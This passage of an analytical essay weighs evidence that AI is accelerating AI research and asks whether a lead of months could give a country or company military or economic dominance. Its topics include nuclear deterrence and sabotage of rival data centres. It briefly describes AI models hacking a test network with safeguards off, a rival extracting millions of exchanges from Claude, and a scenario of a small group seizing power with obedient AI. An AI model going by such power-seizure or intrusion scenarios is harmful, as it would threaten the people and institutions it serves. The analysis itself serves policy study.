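Cotra's calculation depends heavily on the twofold speed-up. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and fall to 1.4 when models from other labs are included, according to Lorica. With a 1.4-fold speed-up, the same reasoning gives a roughly threefold gain in labour, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

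Even a tenfold gain in labour would fail Cunningham and colleagues' test as they calibrated it. If labour and experiments matter equally, that gain raises research effort 3.2 times. Spread over at least 16 ECI points, the increase is at most 7% a point, which is below the 15% threshold but about equal to the threshold that follows from tenfold software progress.

Research can also speed up because a lab puts more resources into it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but training compute doesn't include the chips that run coding agents. A lab that keeps buying more AI labour can speed up its research for years, even while the feedback loop is too weak to drive acceleration by itself.

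Anthropic also had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence in it shortly before a share offering that sought a $1.4 trillion valuation. These facts are not evidence that METR's conclusion is wrong.

### Acceleration in narrow abilities

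The feedback loop needs models that are good at improving algorithms, even if they are good at nothing else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which determine how much AI adds to the economy. They think that in the near term, narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate alone than together with broad ones. Broad capabilities could keep growing at their old pace, for example because data on messy real-world work remains scarce.

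A narrow acceleration would first affect work that computers can check easily, such as coding, games and mathematics. Aschenbrenner's forecast requires broader progress, since the superintelligence he describes would outperform people in nearly every field. The evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it is consistent with either a narrow or a broad acceleration. Narrow progress could lead to broader progress, for instance if AI systems searching for better benchmark scores found a way for models to learn efficiently while they work.

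AI may also speed up only some parts of AI research, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose a lab's training costs divide equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them almost free. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, but almost all the remaining cost then comes from the other process. Some improvements also have low limits. If code uses half of a chip's capacity, perfect code can only double the chip's output. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with changes that are cheap to test, such as making finished models run faster, and least with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

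### Adding chips and revenue to the loop

These calculations hold computing power fixed. But more capable AI also earns money, which buys more chips and data, and AI can help design better chips. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek worked out when several such feedback loops can together sustain an acceleration, even if each is too weak to do so alone.

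Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises software progress by 0.7% and hardware progress by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in hardware raises hardware progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Neither field can keep accelerating on its own. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each rises by 1.1%, and both accelerate. In general, progress accelerates if the combined feedback, measured by the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of all these effects, is above 1.

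Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to an AI company and add up three channels:

- the software loop, in which better algorithms make models better at research
- income that pays for more training compute and data, which improve the models directly
- income that pays for more experiments and more AI researchers, which improve the algorithms

Their calibration puts the software loop at about 0.56, so the other two channels have to add 0.44 to bring the total to 1. They do this if each ECI point raises the company's budget by about 4%, assuming that computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort and leaving data aside. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If better models caused all of that growth, each point raised revenue by up to 10%.

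This makes acceleration look much easier to reach, but it's a different kind from the one Aschenbrenner forecast. It depends on new chips, and their supply grows slowly once existing factories are full. Prices would also rise if every lab bought more at once. And much of the labs' spending comes from investors, whose expectations can change faster than revenue.

The same loop is far weaker for the economy as a whole. In a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

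### The case that the loop could overcome the frictions

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge that the early evidence is mixed but suggests AI could overcome the obstacles. Their co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, which doesn't require infinite growth.

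Their most optimistic evidence, on diminishing returns, comes from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI. These range from 1.2 to 1.9, with research effort measured by the number of people publishing papers. With these estimates and an initial software doubling time of 4.5 months, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after 17 months.

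Those estimates leave out computing power, and Ho and Whitfill themselves concluded that r would have to be about 3 with a fixed stock of chips. The calculation also uses a λ of 1.4, which means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists expect it to make progress less than twice as fast. With a λ of 0.4 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about four and a half years. But the calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of automated researchers.

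Chan and colleagues are more cautious about the other obstacles:

- **Computing:** If experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether they do.
- **Data:** Text from the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the present pace after 2028. AI research can generate its own data, because agents can test a change and see the result, while fields such as biology depend on slower feedback.
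- **Hard-to-automate tasks:** They rely on the model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can overcome the tasks that remain. This is indirect support for an explosion in software alone.
- **Slow processes:** They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would delay progress.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automated research haven't reached the threshold but are "likely approaching" it, citing Cunningham and colleagues. Naam draws on the same rough calibration but emphasises how far the loop falls short of the threshold on past data, while Chan and colleagues emphasise how quickly the inputs are changing. They also argue that governments should prepare before the evidence is conclusive, because there might be too little time to act once an explosion began.

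### The data that would show an acceleration

Both papers ask for much of the same information.

| Data from the labs | What it would show | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency, including the compute used to train recent models | The returns to research effort | Both |
| Research spending on people, experiments and running AI researchers | How fast effort is growing and how strong the loop is | Both |
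| Share of research advances that AI produces | How far automation has gone | Both |
| Randomised trials of how much a more capable model helps researchers | A direct measurement to compare with the 15% | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Staff numbers by seniority and role | How fast human research labour is growing | Cunningham and colleagues |
| How much computing, data, unautomated tasks and slow processes delay research | Whether an acceleration would last | Chan and colleagues |
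| How labs oversee AI researchers, and any incidents | The risk of losing control | Chan and colleagues |

The spending figures would probably be the most useful and the easiest to produce, since a lab already knows what it pays for chips and staff. They would replace the guess about what share of the budget goes to AI researchers. That share largely determines whether the feedback loop is at half strength or a tenth.

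Cunningham and colleagues limit their list to what they think companies could feasibly share with the public. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors, because existing rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI inside labs or don't specify what to report. Voluntary disclosure may not be enough. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

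## Whether a short lead would give military superiority

Anthropic's redactions protect whatever lead it has over other developers. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few months, which in most industries brings some extra sales, could decide a war during an intelligence explosion.

*Situational Awareness* argues, briefly in its second chapter and at length in a later one, *The Free World Must Prevail*, that a short lead could give one side military superiority. It claims that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the advantage an American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. If the explosion is fast, it adds, a lead of "mere months" might be enough, because one side could have AI at roughly human level while the other had AI far above it. Chan and colleagues also warn that small leads could become decisive.

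In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of superiority a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a project's technology and other strengths would let it dominate the whole world. He thought that whether a project gained this advantage would depend on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competitors. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in days, the nearest rival has probably not started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Aschenbrenner's explosion takes about a year, and Bostrom thought either outcome was possible at that speed.

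### The historical comparisons

In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, yet it destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

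The 1991 Gulf War shows that a gap in ordinary technology can be overwhelming. But the coalition already owned its advanced weapons and had trained its troops to use them. It still spent more than five months moving forces to the region, and then five weeks bombing, before the ground war began. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

Aschenbrenner's older examples are the conquests of the Aztec empire by Hernán Cortés and about 500 Spaniards, and of the Inca empire by Francisco Pizarro and about 300. He attributes both to better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic cunning. But disease and local politics were also major causes. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies fought beside Cortés. Even so, he needed two years to take the capital and had to flee it once. Pizarro arrived just after an Inca civil war. The conquests are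 better evidence for the value of cunning than for the value of weapons, since a small force won by exploiting its enemies' divisions. A superintelligent AI might be good at exploiting such divisions, but it would need people willing to act on its advice.

### The arithmetic of a lead

If AI software improves at ten times its old pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If the old pace was half an order of magnitude a year, the leader's software would be about 18 times as efficient as its rival's.

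| Lead | Worth at twice the old pace | Worth at 10 times | Worth at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 200 years |

METR estimates that AI research at Anthropic now runs at roughly twice the old pace. At ten times the old pace, a country would need a lead of two to three years to match the coalition's 20 to 30 year lead over Iraq in the Gulf War, and then only if weapons research sped up as much as AI research. If the country led by only three months, its weapons research would have to run 80 to 120 times faster than before. So the Gulf War supports Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of years much better than his claim about a lead of months, which depends on AI being useful as a weapon almost as soon as it exists.

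The two and a half years also count only software, so they equal about 15 months of overall progress on Davidson and Houlden's measure.

The leader's software advantage wouldn't last if a rival followed the same path three months later. In the run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation with central values, the leader's software has doubled in efficiency 25 times after 7.7 months, while a rival three months behind has managed 15 doublings. That is a thousandfold difference, equal to two and a half years of progress at the pace before automation. The gap falls to under five doublings by the fifteenth month and about one by the twenty-ninth, because a three-month delay makes much less difference once progress has slowed. A leader in this scenario has about a year to make its advantage permanent. If returns to research stayed high for longer, the gap would grow larger before it closed.

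### From better software to deployed weapons

A country with a thousandfold advantage in software efficiency would still have to use its AI to design, test and manufacture weapons, and to teach its forces to use them, before it had a military advantage. Weapons research would also compete with AI research for the same chips, so starting it early would slow the intelligence explosion.

In *AI and International Security*, OpenAI researchers Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. A century of progress would then fit into the 2030s. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, submarine detection would be fifty years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that submarine retired.

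This alarming example describes a decade of faster science, and a lead of a few months would bring only a small part of that progress. Pruet and colleagues also say that researchers have very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science and no sound way to project future gains.

Manufacturing would take longer still. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, but concedes that robots could lag by a few years. Engineers would have to solve the remaining software problems, test machines in the physical world and build up production before robots could build the factories themselves. A leader only months ahead would therefore have to fight mostly with the weapons it already had.

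Armed forces also adopt new technology slowly. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw "is wired shut".

Slowness can also help an attacker, because defenders are just as slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that changes to strategic defences are generally very slow, so a country might be unable to fix weaknesses as fast as a rival's AI found them. It also suggests that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, at the risk of a destabilising arms race.

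### Spies and fast followers

Aschenbrenner's own account of Chinese espionage is one of the better arguments against a lasting lead. He thinks that someone could explain the most important parts of an algorithmic recipe in a one-hour call, and that American labs' security in 2024 made theft almost trivial. A country that stole the weights of an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion without training the model itself. If it took fewer precautions, it might overtake the country it stole from.

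A rival that stole the leader's software would still need chips to run it. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only a tenth as many copies and experiments. Theft would therefore shorten the lead without necessarily ending it.

Rivals can also learn without breaking in, as MiniMax did when it extracted millions of exchanges from Claude. Pruet and colleagues distinguish secrets about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from secrets about the physical world, which a clever enough person or AI could work out without stealing them. For example, British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which now secures online communication. It kept the discovery secret, but outside researchers made it independently years later.

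The leader may have reasons to give up some of its lead. Aschenbrenner suggests it might have to pause for six months in the middle of the explosion to make its AI safe. A country only two months ahead couldn't do that and stay in front.

### Hacking as the quickest weapon

Cyberattacks don't require factories, so they are the most plausible way to use a lead of months. Aschenbrenner suggests that early superintelligence could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone.

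AI's hacking ability has improved very quickly. In April 2026, a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. In December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, so a lead of one generation raised the success rate on this task from zero to 100% of completed runs.

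But the network had no active defenders, the models ran with their safeguards off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. People monitor an army's networks, and many of those networks run on separate systems with different software. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, so the advantage depends on who gets the better model first and how fast the other side can install its fixes. Even a successful attack may only delay an enemy's response, and the attacker would still need forces ready to exploit the delay.

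### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The main obstacle to a decisive advantage over a country like Russia or China is its nuclear arsenal. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive an attack to destroy much of the attacker's country in return. As long as it has this capability, even a far stronger enemy risks its own cities by attacking.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could make enough interceptors to stop the remaining missiles. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considered these possibilities one by one in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. They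 expect deterrence to survive in most cases.

| Target | How AI could help the attacker | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines | Combines sonar, magnetic and satellite data to pick out faint traces | Tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, jamming and decoys; one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads |
| Missiles on trucks | Searches satellite images and intercepted signals faster than human analysts | Tunnels, netting, decoys and faster driving |
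| Missiles in flight | Predicts their paths and separates warheads from decoys | Less than 30 minutes to respond; decoys often cost much less than interceptors |
| Command networks | Hacks in to block or delay orders | Duplicate systems and bunkers about 700 metres deep; British submarines carry sealed orders in case the government is destroyed |

Several of the defences, such as nets over roads and fake launchers, are cheap and need no advanced AI. Missile defence, by contrast, is expensive even against a small arsenal. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Aschenbrenner points to 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of a 300-missile Iranian attack. At that rate, about ten of a thousand nuclear warheads would still get through.

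An attacker would have to overcome all these defences at about the same time and could never rehearse the whole attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, gives a condition for when a first strike pays:

V > [I + (1 − π) × D] / π

V is the value of winning, I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π (pi) is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. If I is close to zero, an attack with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if V is at least a ninth of D. With a 99% chance, V need only be a ninety-ninth of D, so if retaliation would destroy 100 of the attacker's cities, the attacker would have to value victory at more than about one of them.

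AI could therefore make a first strike much more tempting without making it certain to succeed. But the leader would also have to trust the estimate of π. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon, since China would be trying to deceive it.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect an attack on a nuclear arsenal would have to be. Many academics think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would devastate the attacker. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, and therefore places more value on partial success. The disagreement is about how much damage a government would accept, so better AI won't settle it.

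A very fast explosion is the hardest case for deterrence. Winter-Levy argues that if AI produces a military advantage faster than a threatened country can adapt, that country's forces are vulnerable for a time. He notes that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, though never good enough to destroy them all at once. A rival would see new sensors across an ocean and have time to respond, but software that found launchers in images a country already had might give no warning.

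Pimpale (2026) is more worried, arguing in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could threaten the balance that has limited wars between great powers since the late 1950s. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that AI could weaken deterrence by making military decisions worse, exposing hidden weapons or disabling command systems. A country that feared losing its weapons might also hand launch decisions to machines. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automating launches could preserve the threat of retaliation but make an accidental war more likely.

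Even total technological superiority doesn't guarantee political control. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not use that position to disarm the Soviet Union. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but they can't make North Korea give up what it cares about most. A future leader might not be as restrained, but these cases show that the ability to destroy a rival is different from the ability to control it, which Bostrom's definition requires.

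### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that expected to lose everything might act before the leader finished. Aschenbrenner himself expects rivals to have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before that enemy can build something like an impenetrable missile defence.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter one another from turning an AI lead into dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The sabotage could range from covertly corrupting training runs to physically attacking data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

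The temptation to sabotage a rival would depend on how quickly AI's benefits arrive. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If AI improves gradually as a country adds resources, the lagging country loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead suddenly brings a decisive advantage, attacking may look safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similarly grim result by assuming that the loser of the race ends up with almost nothing and can't retaliate. Its model explains why a government that believed in decisive leads might race or attack, but it can't show that leads would be decisive because it assumes they are.

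Critics have found several weaknesses in the analogy with nuclear deterrence:

- **No clear trigger.** A nuclear attack is unmistakable. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that AI development has no equally clear line for a rival to respond to.
- **Poor visibility.** AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a country could miss a real breakthrough, or sabotage harmless work by mistake.
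- **A weak threat.** Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the MAIM proposal doesn't yet meet established conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond.

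Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. They think threats of sabotage are therefore likely anyway, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. Covert sabotage partly answers Mazarr's point about targets, since corrupting one important training run doesn't require destroying hundreds of buildings. But it doesn't solve the visibility problem, because an outsider might see the same data centres using the same electricity while the models improved a thousandfold.

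In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) of RAND propose making a rival's lead less dangerous instead of trying to prevent it. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, an idea borrowed from the Cold War, when each side protected enough weapons to survive a first blow. They also argue that expecting the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. Jackson (2026), also for RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country that lost the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later. Both strategies depend on the trailing country having time to recover, which the fastest versions of the explosion might not allow.

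## Whether a short lead would give economic dominance

A country could dominate its rivals without defeating them if its economy grew to many times the size of theirs. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring economic growth of 30% a year or more, and quite possibly several doublings a year. At 30% an economy doubles in about two years and eight months, compared with 35 years at 2%.

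### From software to factories

Aschenbrenner thinks robots mainly lack good control software, which automated researchers could write. AI would first direct human factory workers, and robots would then replace those workers. Robot factories could then build more robot factories, which he imagines covering the Nevada desert.

Today a country can't double its output just by doubling its machines, because it has a roughly fixed number of workers to run them. Each new machine therefore adds less output than the last, which economists call diminishing returns to capital. If machines can do all the work, a country that doubles its machines also doubles its labour, so output doubles too.

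Suppose an economy has $100 of machines that never wear out and make $50 of goods a year, and the owners turn all the goods into more machines. With full automation, output grows by 50% every year. With a fixed workforce, if 1% more machines add 0.4% to output (about right for the United States), growth is 18% in the first year and 5% in the tenth. After ten years, output is 2.5 times as large with the fixed workforce and 58 times as large with full automation.

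Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work with 2017 production methods, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If half the output went to consumers instead of new machines, doubling would take 20 months. The estimate requires AI that can do every kind of job those industries need, but it assumes no new inventions and no superintelligence, so it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

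Growth would start slowly because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. In Binder's model, total production takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill expect the industrial explosion to go through three phases, in which AI directs human workers, then robots build robots, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss the case for doubling times of a week. Forethought acknowledges elsewhere that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Binder objects that one widely cited low estimate, about 1% added to US GDP over a decade, effectively assumes that AI stays as capable as it was in 2023.

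### When faster growth becomes dominance

If every economy doubles once a year, a country that starts early stays ahead by the same ratio. Binder notes that a two-year head start then means four times the production. The table extends that calculation to two countries that start at the same size and don't learn from each other.

| Head start | Output doubles every two years | Every year | Every month |
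|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.09 times the rival's | 1.19 times | 8 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4,096 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 4 times | 17 million times |

At Binder's pace, a three-month lead gives the leader 19% more production, which is far from dominance. A short lead would be decisive only if factories doubled in weeks, or if larger economies grew faster than smaller ones.

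Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the second possibility. Once output can buy more labour, a larger economy may also improve its technology faster, so its growth rate rises with its size. Suppose one economy has a size of 60 and grows at 6% a year, another has a size of 40 and grows at 4%, and each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. By the time the larger economy has grown a hundredfold, the smaller one has not quite tripled, and the ratio between them has risen from 1.5 to about 51.

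Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the countries producing the rest could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks AI could take the United States past that point, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold in the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A share of a quarter can't rise eightfold, so the 70% figure only makes sense if the ratio of American to foreign output does. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

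But no country makes everything it needs. Chipmakers everywhere rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML, for example. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still be ahead, and could recover within a few years if its economy doubled annually. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

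Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection to the idea that a short lead would give economic dominance. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. Rivals can take apart robots they buy and train their own AI on the answers of models they pay to use. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems to foreign manufacturers, so the new robots would mostly be built abroad.

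Stopping this would take a large and well-coordinated effort. An American government would have to block profitable sales and make the country poorer for a while, and competing companies would resist. Forethought thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's controls on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind. It also considers a scenario in which a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to enforce the restrictions. Automated research might make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would know them, but it wouldn't hide a product that the leader sells.

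A bloc might also hesitate to set a precedent that could be used against some of its own members. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. This worry applies mainly to blocs, because a single government could prevent its own regions from breaking away.

Even if one country got far ahead, others might catch up once technology approached its limits. Forethought suggests the leader could make its position permanent by claiming energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of that energy.

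### A lead held by one company

Economic dominance would be harder for a company to achieve than for a country. Forethought describes a company that automates AI research first, uses its better software to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips, and ends up with nearly all of the world's cognitive labour. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, which totals about $400 trillion.

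If the company acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, this would take nine years. Forethought later added that it is better to compare with AI after a software intelligence explosion, which could make much faster doubling possible.

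A company is easier to coordinate than a country and could refuse any trade that helped rivals catch up. But its government would have strong security reasons to intervene long before the company owned half the world's industry. A company could also face an antitrust case, which a country could not. Forethought considers it unlikely but plausible that a company would reach that level of ownership.

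### Slow tasks, scarce materials and institutions

Some work will probably stay hard to automate. The remaining human work limits how fast a research lab can go, but in an economy it limits how large production can get before it needs more workers. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. The calculation assumes the freed workers can do the remaining tasks, which might not be true if those tasks needed rare skills.

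Materials look like a weaker limit. Mining is about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would slow growth only slightly. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double, because it would have to build more solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants.

Law and public opposition could slow growth more. Aschenbrenner expects regulation to keep some lawyers and doctors human and to delay robot factories, but thinks military competition could force governments to remove the barriers. Binder makes a similar argument about economic competition, saying that any state that banned the factories would see its neighbours grow rich from them.

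Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI capabilities improve. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They see this as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs, such as computer simulation, rather than as proof that AI won't matter. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published earlier by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, rather than to a separate species.

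Binder replies that slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is a reasonable answer to whether the explosion will happen, but a few years matter a great deal for who wins it. If the leader in AI is three months ahead and every country needs three years to build its first robot factories, the followers will have equally good software before the factories make much difference. The country that builds fastest might then win. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance this way.

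### Whether research comes first

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* challenges the order of events in Aschenbrenner's forecast. It estimates that research and development produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, while added capital produced about half. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on all labour as on research labour. Automating ordinary jobs should therefore be worth much more than automating research.

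Epoch AI also expects AI to automate ordinary jobs before research, because research takes more than abstract reasoning. It judged that a medical scientist could do only 6 of 14 listed tasks by reasoning alone. On this view, people would see widespread automation across the economy well before AI took over research, and no company could gain a decisive lead unnoticed.

The medical example is weak evidence about AI research, which people do entirely on computers. So far AI has changed the labs more than the rest of the economy, where most executives still report no effect on productivity or employment. But Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI agree that the largest economic gains come from replacing labour across the economy. To get those gains, a leader has to put its AI into millions of workplaces, where rivals can study it.

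### How long leads last now

The top AI companies are very close together. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 points on a widely used index from Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 (Souissi 2026, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*). By 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time.

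Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a few months behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open-weight scores on the Progress Index. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

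Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on questions that resemble public tests, so the private benchmarks may reflect real ability better.

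Leaders also lose their pricing power quickly. The cost of a given score falls 13-fold a year on average, but Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that it falls fastest at the start, by 66% in a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability only briefly before competition and better technology push the price down.

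Even so, followers don't necessarily take the leaders' business. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading companies' own models get cheaper too. Interconnects adds that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". A company can therefore profit from a permanent three-month lead, as long as customers keep paying for the newest abilities.

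These lags might change during an intelligence explosion. Followers now learn partly from the models leaders sell. A lab that kept its best models for its own research would give followers much less to copy, and others could no longer judge the quality of its software from its prices. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the measured scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer than 93 days.

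To turn a software lead into an industrial one, the leader would have to use its better software to make factories double much faster before rivals caught up. In Davidson and Houlden's central simulation, most of a three-month software lead is gone within two and a half years, while Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years.
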